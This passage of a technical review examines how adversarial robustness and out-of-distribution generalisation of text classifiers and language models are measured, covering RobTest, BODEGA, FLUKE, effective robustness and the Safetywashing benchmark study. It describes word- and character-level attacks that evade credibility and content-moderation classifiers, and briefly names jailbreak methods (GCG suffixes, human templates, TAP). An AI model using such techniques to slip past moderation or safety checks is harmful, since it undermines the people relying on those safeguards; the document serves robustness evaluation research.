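| Correct before the attack | 94 | 70 |
| Correct answers flipped | 47 | 28 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 40% |
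| Accuracy under attack | 47% | 42% |
| Flips that people judge valid | 20 | 21 |
| Success rate, valid flips only | 21% | 30% |
| Accuracy, valid flips only | 74% | 49% |

B resists the attack better by success rate, although A gets more reviews right under attack. After people check the flips, A is ahead on both measures, because most of the texts that seemed to fool A had changed in meaning and A was right to change its answer. A table with only the 50% and 40% success rates would make the wrong model look better. A single correctness rate for the whole attack, like the one used to calculate potency, wouldn't fix this, because the share of valid flips under direct attack can differ between models.

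### Search budgets

Suppose a classifier mislabels 3% of the acceptable rewordings of every review. If an attacker tries one random rewording per review, accuracy is 97%. Accuracy falls to 74% with ten independent tries (0.97^10) and to 5% with a hundred (0.97^100). The classifier is the same each time, so accuracy under attack means little without the number of tries.

Chen and colleagues generated at least 100 altered versions of each text, with very light typing errors. RoBERTa-base coped with these on average, but its score dropped sharply when the researchers counted a text as correct only if the model got every version right.

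Research on images had the same problem earlier. *RobustBench* (2020) describes evaluations that overestimated robustness. It reports that almost all the models tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, were weaker than their original papers had reported. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still lists uneven computing budgets, mismatched models and unverified attack code among the causes of a "false sense of security". Its benchmark covers only gradient-based attacks.

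A fixed cap on queries can restrict attacks on long texts much more than attacks on short ones. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) reports that DeepWordBug used an average of 27 queries on single sentences and 391 on news articles. A cap of 100 queries would hardly affect attacks on the sentences, but on most articles it would probably stop the attack before it had finished ranking the words by influence. The articles would then seem much harder to attack than they are.

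But more queries don't guarantee a stronger attack. On the news articles, a genetic algorithm used 1,741 queries on average and changed 81% of decisions, while BERT-Attack changed 90% with 910. To rule out a weak search, a tester has to try several kinds of search as well as more queries.

### RobTest: eight kinds of change at five strengths

Chen and colleagues built a toolkit, RobTest, that tests a model on eight kinds of change, which they call dimensions. It applies each at several strengths. For malicious character changes, strength is the share of characters altered, and for word changes it is the share of words. For changes to whole sentences, it is the distance between the old and new sentence embeddings. Three people judged 50 successful examples of each kind at each strength, with these results for a mild and a severe level:

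| Dimension | What it does | Valid at strength 0.1 (%) | Valid at strength 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Deletes, inserts, replaces, swaps or repeats characters | 94 | 2 |
| Glyph | Uses characters that look alike | 98 | 70 |
| Phonetic | Respells words so that they sound the same | 100 | 98 |
| Synonym | Replaces words using a dictionary of meanings | 32 | 14 |
| Contextual | Replaces words with a language model's suggestions | 44 | 6 |
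| Inflection | Changes grammatical forms, such as "watch" to "watched" | 100 | 98 |
| Syntax | Rebuilds the sentence on a different pattern | 28 | 0 |
| Distraction | Adds irrelevant text at the end | 94 | 64 |

RobTest gives less weight to stronger changes rather than filtering out individual texts, because stronger changes are more often invalid. Chen and colleagues found that the strength of a change predicted human judgments of validity better than the usual filters, which use grammar errors, sentence similarity or the probability a language model assigns to the text. A similarity filter may, for instance, reject a harmless misspelling such as "chancs".

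Let θ₁ to θ₅ be the model's scores at strengths 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The final score is V₅, where

V₁ = θ₁ and V_t = β × V_(t−1) + (1 − β) × θ_t

With β = 0.5, the value that Chen and colleagues use, the five levels of change get weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, from mildest to strongest. A model that scores 90, 80, 50, 20 and 5 on these levels would have a final score of 72.8, compared with a plain average of 49. Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller β for high-stakes uses, to give more weight to heavily altered texts, but in their formula a smaller β gives more weight to mildly altered ones.

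The weights don't correct for differences between dimensions. Only 44% of the synonym examples were valid even at the lowest strength, 0.05, whereas 98% of the inflection examples were valid at the highest strength. Using the same weights for both leaves many invalid texts in the synonym score and discards useful evidence from the inflection score. As a better method for future work, Chen and colleagues suggest using the human validity rates as weights.

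Chen and colleagues ran RobTest on RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large with film reviews, news stories and online comments. Each model's score varied widely between dimensions. RoBERTa-base, for example, often failed on unusual sentence structures and malicious character changes. They conclude that resistance to one kind of change, such as inflection, doesn't guarantee resistance to another, such as typing errors, and that testing with a single attack is inadequate.

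This shows that one score can't describe a model's strengths and weaknesses, but it doesn't show that one score would rank models wrongly. On the film reviews, RoBERTa-large did better than RoBERTa-base on every dimension, so any one dimension would have ranked them correctly. Some of the variation may also come from the different shares of invalid texts. The fact-checking systems tested on FEVER are better evidence that rankings can change with the test, since the Transformer came first on rewritten claims that kept their meaning and last of the four strong systems on negated ones.

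RobTest also compares attacks guided by the model's confidence scores with attacks that follow fixed rules. The guided attacks lowered the average score more. But the rule-based attacks did more damage when a single failure was enough to count a text as wrong, probably because the guided attacks changed only words ranked as important and so produced a narrower range of texts.

### BODEGA: success multiplied by similarity

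Przybyła and colleagues created the benchmark BODEGA to test classifiers that judge whether a text is credible. Its four tasks are to spot hyperpartisan news articles, propaganda in single sentences, false claims (given evidence from FEVER) and rumours in Twitter threads. A fixed limit on similarity is hard to justify for such different texts, so BODEGA makes similarity part of the score:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

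The confusion score is 1 if the classifier's decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same, and runs from 0 to 1. The character score is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits between the original and altered texts to the length of the longer one. The benchmark multiplies the three scores for each attacked text and averages the results.

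In the paper's hypothetical example, an attacker takes the false headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" and replaces "approaching" with "coming". That takes 7 edits in 67 characters, so the character score is 0.90. If the classifier changed its decision and BLEURT gave 0.85 (a made-up value), the BODEGA score would be 0.76.

The researchers ran eight attacks on four classifiers: a two-way LSTM trained from scratch, BERT, and two sizes of Google's 2024 language model Gemma. These are the averages over the four classifiers for hyperpartisan news:

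| Attack | Decisions changed (%) | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 90 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 910 |
| SCPN | 82 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 12 |
| Genetic algorithm | 81 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 1,741 |
| PWWS | 79 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 2,052 |
| TextFooler | 77 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 793 |
| BAE | 60 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 589 |
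| SememePSO | 40 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 309 |
| DeepWordBug | 33 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 391 |

SCPN, which paraphrases the whole text, ranks second by decisions changed but last by BODEGA score, because it preserves very little of the article. BERT-Attack has the highest BODEGA score on three of the four tasks, and the genetic algorithm has the highest on the fourth, propaganda.

Similarity does not guarantee validity. BERT-Attack made a true claim false by changing a single character, so that *Hannah and Her Sisters* became a 1987 film instead of a 1986 one. The researchers read the 20 highest-scoring examples per task from BERT-Attack's run on the LSTM and judged that 82.5% had kept their meaning. This included all 20 examples for propaganda, 19 for news, 15 for fact-checking and 12 for rumours. Because these were the highest-scoring examples, the rest probably kept their meaning less often.

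The percentage of decisions changed is also different from the attack success rate, because it includes texts that the classifier had wrong before the attack. BODEGA's *targeted* test avoids this by attacking only non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly flagged. The table gives the best score that any of the eight attacks reached in the targeted test, so lower is better for the classifier:

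| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The LSTM, by far the smallest model, is the easiest to attack. Of the other three, BERT resists attacks best on every task except news, even though Gemma usually classifies unaltered texts more accurately. On fact-checking, the best attack on Gemma 7B scores 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer and larger models aren't less vulnerable, and that a smaller one may sometimes be the better choice for content moderation.

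The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker than it looks. The propaganda and rumour tests include at most about 120 and 135 non-credible texts, so the small gaps there could be chance. The fact-checking gap is less likely to be chance. With about 200 texts per model, BERT-Attack changed 80% of Gemma 7B's decisions and 62% of BERT's, a difference of about four standard errors. But the gap on news is just as clear, and there the larger model was more robust. The models also differ in more than size, since the team trained all of BERT's parameters but adapted Gemma with a method that needs less compute, at reduced numerical precision.

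### Old attacks on new models

The choice of attack can reverse BODEGA's result on size. These are the decisions changed on fact-checking in the untargeted test, which includes all the texts:

| Attack | LSTM (%) | BERT (%) | Gemma 2B (%) | Gemma 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 86 | 77 | 83 | 85 |
| TextFooler | 82 | 70 | 65 | 63 |
| PWWS | 82 | 69 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepWordBug | 58 | 53 | 9 | 6 |

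An attacker can pick the attack that works best, and by that standard Gemma 7B is weaker than BERT here, even though six of the eight attacks changed fewer of its decisions. Testing only with DeepWordBug, which dates from 2018, would have made Gemma 7B look almost completely robust.

DeepWordBug misspells an important word so that the model no longer recognises it, and Gemma may recognise more misspellings. Newer models can still be vulnerable to other character changes. In Lan and colleagues' tests, for example, Jev held up far better against DeepWordBug than against Charmer, a character attack with a much longer search. A low score from an old attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness until a newer or longer search of the same kind has also failed.

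### What to look for in a published table

The table should list clean accuracy and the number of texts attacked beside each entry. Readers can then convert between success rate and accuracy under attack, and see whether a model had few correct answers to begin with. The table should also give the share of successful examples that are valid, who judged them and how many they checked. If the attack was direct, that share should be reported separately for each model. For the search, the table should give the cap on queries, the average number used, and preferably the success rate at several caps.

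Each rate also needs a confidence interval. Gupta and colleagues' 6% comes from at most 100 texts, so its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 12% or wider. Chen and colleagues judged 50 examples per cell, so their 44% for mild synonym changes has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. In the example of models A and B, the success rates of 50% and 40% came from 94 and 70 initially correct answers. If we treat the two samples as independent, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 reviews instead of 100, the margin would be about 5 points.

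## Accuracy on unseen distributions and its correlation with robustness

To find out whether models that resist attacks also generalise, researchers need a sound test of generalisation as well as a sound attack.

### Building a test from a new source

An out-of-distribution test should change only the source of the texts and keep the task and labelling rules the same. Otherwise a model may lose points for correctly applying the rules it was trained on, as may have happened to the SNLI models on SICK.

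Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, give a good example of how to test models on unseen distributions. They started from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. They made four new test sets, one each from Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had left out, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They matched the length of SQuAD's passages and had online workers write the questions under nearly the same instructions, time limits and pay as for SQuAD.

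The new Wikipedia set was a control. If scores had fallen sharply there, the rebuilt procedure would have been the cause. Scores could also fall because the new questions were harder for everyone, so the researchers practised on 500 questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set themselves. The table compares their results with those of more than 100 existing SQuAD models.

| New test set | Average fall for models (F1 points) | Fall for people (F1 points) |
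|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

People lost about as much on new Wikipedia articles as on Amazon reviews, so the reviews are hardly more difficult for a human reader. Most of the models' 17.4-point loss must therefore come from the change of source. It is unclear which differences between the sources matter. The mix of answer types, for example, predicts a loss of only two or three points on Reddit.

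A tester should also compare the topics and vocabulary of the new source with those of the training data, to check that they differ, and remove any shared documents. The models' scores are a poor guide to this difference, because a model may score well on a source that is very different from its training data. A tester who keeps only the sources on which models fail is selecting data by the models' errors, so the result is not purely a test of generalisation.

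### What "unseen" means for models trained on the web

If a language model was trained on much of the web, its training data may include the test questions, labelled examples of the same task, or thousands of texts of the same kind. Texts written after the developer collected the data can't be in it, but a new phone review still looks much like the old ones.

Gupta and colleagues ran into this problem in two experiments. For one, they chose Mistral-7B because, according to its release information, its instruction data didn't include the standard NLP training sets. However, the web text used earlier in its training may have included them. For the other, they used Flan-T5-11B, whose training included the training data of all but one of the datasets in question.

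When researchers call a source "unseen" for a pretrained model such as BERT, they usually mean only that the fine-tuning used no labelled examples from it. Testers often don't know even that about a general-purpose model, so a report should state what they do know about the training data.

### Old test pairs, checklists and contrast sets

Gupta and colleagues also examined whether the usual tests of generalisation still reveal failures. From 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, they collected 101 pairings of a training set with an unfamiliar or deliberately difficult test set. They fine-tuned their 19 models on the 13 training sets in these pairings.

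They judged a pair no longer informative if at least one model scored over 90% on familiar data and lost no more than three points on the unfamiliar test. Fourteen pairs met this standard, most of them with a fairly small model. Almost all the pairs for fact verification and recognising paraphrases still caused larger losses. In reading comprehension, no model had an F1 score above 90 on familiar data and a similar score on a new source. The standard is lenient because only one of the 19 models has to succeed. Meeting it shows that some model can handle the change of source, but testers still have to check the model they plan to use.

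Gupta and colleagues looked separately at challenge sets, which people design to expose a particular weakness. Sentiment classifiers did well. The best one scored 95.7% on film reviews that people had minimally edited, only 0.3 points below its ordinary score. But on PAWS, which pairs questions that share most of their words and may still differ in meaning, the best model scored 50.9%, 42 points below its ordinary score. Inference models also failed on several sets. Because challenge sets are fixed, they don't measure resistance to attacks that search for inputs a model gets wrong. They also differ from typical distribution shifts, where the text comes from a new source, and the team advises researchers to state which kind of unfamiliar data they mean.

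CheckList, a method from 2020, uses simple examples to test basic skills one at a time, such as understanding negation or recognising synonyms. All 19 models tested scored above 89% at recognising duplicate questions on the ordinary test, but their overall CheckList scores went as low as 51%. Each model exceeded 95% on fewer than 45% of the 53 tests, and on seven tests every model scored 60% or lower. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests accuracy fell by 10% from one size to the next.

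A *contrast set* is a group of nearly identical examples with different correct labels. A model is consistent on the group only if it labels every member correctly. Flan-T5-11B's consistency was much lower than its accuracy on the original examples, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help on any dataset. Some of this gap is expected, because a model that gets each example right 90% of the time would be consistent on only 81% of pairs if its errors were independent. Consistency was high on film reviews but still low on the other datasets, even those where it had risen a lot since 2020.

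### FLUKE: seventeen controlled changes of wording

These models date from 2023 or earlier. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, included newer ones, such as the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. They made 17 kinds of small change to existing test examples. For "everyone loves dogs", a spelling change gives "evryone loves dogs", a syntax change gives "dogs are loved by everyone", and a negation gives "no one loves dogs". Other changes affect punctuation, style, dialect, place names or length.

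GPT-4o wrote the changes. For the four classification tasks, paid annotators then rejected any text that was unnatural or lacked the intended change. They also relabelled the altered texts without seeing the old labels, because a negation may reverse the right answer. For the two generation tasks, the researchers did a shorter check themselves. About 100 examples remained for each change on each task.

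The *unrobustness* score, U, is the percentage of examples on which a model's correctness changes:

U = 100 × average of | m − o |

For each example, o is 1 if the model answered the original correctly and 0 if it didn't, and m is the same for the altered version. For one task, finding names, o and m are instead F1 scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 originals right. After a change of wording, it gets eight of those wrong and six of the other 20 right. Its accuracy falls by only two points, but U is 14. The table gives U for each task, averaged over all the changes the researchers applied.

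| Task | BERT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people, places and so on | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 12.7 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| School mathematics | – | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Following instructions | – | 10.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 12.3 |

The reasoning models were the steadiest on mathematics but the least steady at finding names, where even BERT did better. Replacing names and customs with those of less represented regions was the most disruptive change for finding names (an average U of 25.8) but had little effect on mathematics (4.0). Negation was the most disruptive change for mathematics (12.8) because models often ignored the altered condition in their answers, which Otmakhova and colleagues see as a sign of memorisation.

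Increasing model size helped mainly with superficial changes. On mathematics, the average fell from 10.8 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 4.2 with 70 billion, then rose to 5.5 with 405 billion. Negation remained a problem at all three sizes, with scores of 22, 17 and 18.

U has to be read together with accuracy, because a model that is always wrong scores zero and gains count the same as losses. Most of the effect of regional names was an improvement, since models usually recognised the altered names more easily. Some models may also give different answers when asked the same question twice, which would raise U without any change of wording. FLUKE's changes don't depend on the errors of the model being scored, so it measures generalisation to unfamiliar wording rather than resistance to an attack.

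### The near-linear relation and effective robustness

When researchers plot each model's accuracy on a new source against its clean accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line. For the SQuAD models, a line accounts for 97% of the variation in scores on the New York Times (R² = 0.97) and 89% on Amazon reviews (R² = 0.89). The slope for Amazon is 1.36, so a model that scores one point higher on SQuAD tends to score 1.36 points higher on Amazon.

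In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in more than 3,000 image models. Changing the architecture, the training time or the number of training examples usually moved a model along the line rather than off it. The line fits better on a *probit* scale, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. A one-point improvement therefore counts for more near 100% than near 50%, which makes sense because there is less room left to improve.

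*Effective robustness* is a model's vertical distance from the line:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

Here β gives the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with that clean accuracy. The SQuAD models show why this differs from the raw score:

| Model | SQuAD (F1) | Amazon reviews (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 |
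| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 |

BERT-Large leads BiDAF by 24.6 points on Amazon. The slope of 1.36 predicts a lead of 21.1 from their SQuAD scores, so BERT-Large's effective robustness is only 3.5 points higher, or about one point higher with the better-fitting probit line. BERT-Large therefore generalises better than BiDAF mostly because it is better at the task. The two versions of XLNet are almost equal on SQuAD, but XLNet-123 scores four points higher on Amazon. Its effective robustness is over four points higher on either scale, so its advantage over XLNet can't be predicted from their SQuAD scores.

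In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) measured the effective robustness of over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Fully fine-tuned models followed the same trend regardless of architecture, and their size made little difference to their effective robustness. Models prompted with few or no examples lay well above the trend.

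Being far above the line can be misleading, though. The best fine-tuned model and the best model with examples in its prompt did about equally well on the new sources. The prompted model had more effective robustness only because it scored over ten points lower on SQuAD, so its higher effective robustness is no reason to choose it for the new sources. SQuAD is also less clearly "familiar" to a model that hasn't trained on it, so distance from the line means something different for such a model.

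Accuracy on familiar data doesn't always predict accuracy on new data. In one medical image task, Miller, Taori and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on a new hospital. Which models generalise best can also depend on the source of the new data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* followed language models through fine-tuning and removed the part of each out-of-distribution score that performance on familiar data predicts. The remaining parts were positively correlated for some pairs of new sources and negatively correlated for others. A correlation between robustness to attack and generalisation may therefore depend on which new source the researcher picks.

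### How general ability can create a correlation

A model that is better at a task usually also does better on altered texts and on texts from new sources. The two scores will then rise together across models, even if resistance to attacks and generalisation are not otherwise connected. This could explain the rank correlations of at least 0.67 that Dutt and colleagues found between their test files.

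The SQuAD models show how large the effect can be. Miller, Krauth and colleagues also ran Jia and Liang's attack on them, using the most damaging distracting sentence for each model. On the probit scale, SQuAD scores account for 82% of the variation in scores under this attack and 94% of the variation on Amazon reviews. The correlations are the square roots of these shares, 0.91 and 0.97. If ability on SQuAD were the only link between the attack scores and the Amazon scores, their correlation would be

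0.91 × 0.97 = 0.88

The 0.88 correlation reflects only that some models are better at answering questions, so it is not evidence that robustness and generalisation go together.

The usual remedy is a *partial correlation*, which removes what clean accuracy predicts from both scores. Let A be the score under attack, O the OOD score and C clean accuracy, and let r be the correlation between two of them:

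partial correlation of A and O = (r_AO − r_AC × r_OC) / √[(1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_OC²)]

With the SQuAD figures, a raw correlation of 0.88 gives a partial correlation of about zero, while 0.93 would give about 0.5 and 0.83 about −0.5. Controlling for ability can therefore turn two strong raw correlations into partial correlations with opposite signs, and the calculation is sensitive to small errors. It also controls for ability only as well as one clean test measures it, so some of ability's effect may remain.

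Attack success rate excludes the answers that a model got wrong before the attack, but it may not fully separate robustness from general capability, because a more capable model could still lose a smaller share of its correct answers. One could also compare models with nearly equal clean accuracy, such as the two versions of XLNet, or change one thing about a single model and see whether both its robustness and its accuracy on unseen distributions change.

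A linear fit on clean accuracy leaves 18% of the variation in attack scores unexplained, three times as much as for Amazon reviews. More of the difference between models under attack may therefore reflect something other than general ability. The search for a distracting sentence doesn't seem to explain much of the extra variation, because the fit is only slightly better when the sentence is picked at random.

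### Three language models and four benchmarks

*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, a small December 2024 study by April Yang and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the two kinds of robustness within individual models. The researchers tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B on two adversarial benchmarks, PromptRobust and AdvGLUE++. For unfamiliar data, they used 300 product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart and 100 medical cases from DDXPlus.

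They then tried two methods of cleaning up the input. In the *Analytic Hierarchy Process* (AHP), designed for attacks, the model looks for suspicious words, rewrites the text and checks its answer. In *In-Context Rewriting* (ICR), designed for unfamiliar data, the model rewrites a text to resemble a set of examples. These are the changes in accuracy from the untreated model, calculated from the published scores:

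| Model and method | PromptRobust (points) | AdvGLUE++ (points) | Flipkart (points) | DDXPlus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, AHP | −9.2 | +1.2 | +6.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, ICR | −0.4 | +7.6 | −4.0 | +46.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, AHP | −19.1 | −7.2 | +4.8 | −1.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, ICR | +3.5 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −5.0 |
| Mixtral, AHP | +5.3 | −1.2 | +4.0 | +6.6 |
| Mixtral, ICR | −11.0 | +5.8 | +4.3 | +4.0 |

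For each benchmark, Yang and colleagues rescaled a model's accuracies so that its worst method scored 0 and its best scored 1. They paired the adversarial results with the out-of-distribution results and fitted a line. The line was roughly flat for Llama-2-7B, sloped downward for Llama-2-13B and sloped upward for Mixtral.

Comparing methods on the same model is sensible because it holds general ability roughly constant. But each pair of benchmarks gives only about three points per model, one for the untreated model and one for each method. With three random points, two unrelated, normally distributed measures have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time. Combining the four pairs of benchmarks gives more points, but they aren't independent because they come from the same few runs.

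The rescaling also magnifies noise. Llama-2-13B's accuracies on DDXPlus ranged from 16.0% to 21.8%, and each has a standard error of about four points because it was measured on 100 cases. Rescaling maps this 5.8-point range onto 0 to 1, as it does the model's 22.6-point range on PromptRobust.

Single results can matter a lot in such a small set. Mixtral's 5.3-point gain from AHP on PromptRobust comes entirely from one of the five attack types, on which accuracy rose from 48.8% to 86.0%. AHP lowered accuracy on the other four by an average of about 2.6 points. Llama-2-7B's 46-point gain on DDXPlus may be a misprint, because the table gives an accuracy of 0.600 beside a recall of 0.160, and the two figures are equal in every other entry for that benchmark. The same model's untreated accuracy on Flipkart has a similar mismatch, 0.713 beside 0.813.

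The benchmarks also limit the conclusion. Yang and colleagues suspect that Flipkart reviews may be more familiar to Mixtral than to the Llama models. AdvGLUE++ consists of examples made against other language models, so its scores here reflect transferred attacks. The three slopes therefore don't support a claim about size or architecture, and Yang and colleagues call for more models and benchmarks.

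### Robustness benchmarks that track general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used more models to study the related question of whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They gave 26 chat models twelve tests of knowledge, language and reasoning. They then calculated a capability score for each model from the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, which accounted for 71% of the variation. They compared the models' ranking by capability score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

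| Benchmark | What the models face | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Inference pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | Altered classification texts, made against BERT and RoBERTa | 0.655 |
| Plain GLUE | The same tasks without alterations | 0.617 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Altered texts, made against newer language models | 0.458 |
| GCG | Harmful requests with an added string from an automated search | −0.284 |
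| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests in templates that people wrote | −0.314 |
| TAP | Harmful requests that another language model reworded | −0.428 |

The capability tests have an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so ANLI tracks general ability more closely than a typical capability test does, and AdvGLUE tracks it about as closely. AdvGLUE's correlation of 0.655 leaves room for other influences, but plain GLUE, which contains the unaltered tasks and no attacks, leaves as much. A high AdvGLUE score may therefore simply mean that the model is good at those tasks.

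On the last three benchmarks, a higher score means the model resisted more requests. More capable models tended to score slightly worse, although with 26 models the result for GCG is compatible with no correlation (the 95% interval is about −0.6 to +0.1).

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on fixed benchmarks may track ability more closely than scores against attacks that adapt to the model. Their language results can't show this, because all three sets of harmful requests were transferred attacks, which don't adapt to the model being tested. AdvGLUE probably differs from these three sets because of what counts as success. A model does well on AdvGLUE by answering correctly, which takes ability, but does well on the other three by withholding an answer. A weak model may even score well on them because it fails to produce anything harmful.

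Their image results are better evidence. They took 63 models trained to resist attacks and tested them on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of difficult natural photographs, and under a direct attack that searched for each model's errors. Ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.979 with the score on the photographs and at −0.418 with accuracy under attack. In this group, models that did better on unfamiliar photographs were not better at resisting the attack. However, the group is unusual, and the negative correlation may arise because some of the training lowered ordinary accuracy to increase resistance.

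Newer test suites measure the properties separately but still use some of the same benchmarks. *aiXamine* (2026) gives language models separate scores for adversarial robustness, resistance to jailbreaks and OOD robustness. The adversarial score is based on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, and the OOD score on texts whose vocabulary and tone change by varying amounts. If these two scores rose together across models, researchers would first have to rule out general ability as the cause. They would also need to attack each model directly, since testing with AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ doesn't involve searching for that model's errors.

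## Training methods that affect the two properties differently

When researchers compare different models, general ability can explain almost any correlation between their scores. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by training the same architecture in two ways, then measuring each version's clean accuracy, OOD accuracy and robustness to attack on the same test texts with the same attacks. If a training method raises one score but lowers another or leaves it unchanged, the two scores measure different things.

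If both scores rise, the model may simply have become better at the task, so the scores have to be compared with clean accuracy. Small changes also have to be checked with repeated runs, because training the same model from different random starting values gives slightly different results.

### More data, altered data and less data

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, compared ordinary training on one dataset with four alternatives:

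- **More sources** adds other datasets for the same task.
- **Augmentation** adds altered copies of the training examples.
- **Debiasing** changes the training procedure so that the model learns to ignore shortcuts.
- **Filtering** removes examples that simple classifiers find easy, because these are the likeliest to contain shortcuts.

For natural language inference, they trained RoBERTa on SNLI. The extra source was MultiNLI, and filtering kept only 10% of the SNLI pairs. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score averages results on ten sets of difficult inference pairs, three of them from the HANS collection. They measured robustness by applying six ready-made kinds of change to SNLI's test pairs, and separately by counting how many queries the word-substitution attack BAE needed to fool each model. The column without HANS is calculated from the published scores.

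| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy without HANS (%) | Accuracy on changed pairs (%) | Queries BAE needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6 | 61.74 | 68.4 | 79.65 | 53.6 |
| More sources | 87.8 | 63.30 | 68.7 | 80.00 | 54.4 |
| Augmentation | 87.2 | 63.14 | 68.5 | 79.97 | 55.1 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.37 | 68.6 | 80.07 | 54.8 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 65.75 | 68.4 | 64.25 | 51.1 |

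Filtering seems to improve generalisation and reduce robustness, but the evidence for both effects is less clear than it looks. Filtering raised out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by four points and cut accuracy on the changed pairs by fifteen, and Gokhale and colleagues conclude that it hurts robustness.

The filtered model also lost 27 points of clean accuracy. The ordinary model's score fell by about 10 points from the original pairs to the changed ones, while the filtered model's score rose by 1.65 points. By that comparison, filtering did not make the model less resistant to the changes.

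It is odd for a model to do better on changed pairs, though, and the two figures may come from different test items or training runs. One of the six kinds of change, taken from CheckList, lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so scores on those pairs should be close to clean accuracy and can serve as the baseline instead. The filtered model scored 72.3% on them. On the other five kinds of change, both models kept about 87% of their CheckList score. The filtered model is less accurate either way, but changes of wording don't lower its accuracy proportionally more.

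Like FLUKE's changes, the six kinds of change measure generalisation to unfamiliar wording rather than resistance to an attack. Only the BAE column comes from a search against each model. BAE needed about 5% fewer queries to fool the filtered model, but this difference is small and does not measure how often the attack succeeded.

The gain in OOD accuracy comes almost entirely from HANS, which tests whether models assume a hypothesis is true because its words appear in the premise. For instance, "The neighbour of the teacher slept" doesn't entail "The teacher slept". Two of the three HANS sets account for 34.9 of the 40.1 points that filtering gained across the ten sets, though the filtered model still got only 46.3% and 38.5% right on those two. Without HANS, all five training methods are within 0.3 points of one another. Filtering evidently weakened one shortcut, but there is no sign that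 it helped the model with unfamiliar inference pairs in general.

### Filtering in question answering

For question answering, the team trained BERT on Natural Questions and tested it on six other datasets. To filter the training data, they trained models to guess the answer from the passage without seeing the question, and kept the 10% of examples where the guesses were worst. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one.

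| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Accuracy on changed questions (%) | Queries the attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.76 | 32.91 | 59.54 | 19.6 |
| More sources | 65.07 | 42.69 | 60.98 | 22.0 |
| Augmentation | 63.84 | 32.35 | 60.50 | 21.9 |
| Debiasing | 64.58 | 34.34 | 60.58 | 20.4 |
| Filtering | 49.56 | 21.38 | 47.38 | 19.2 |

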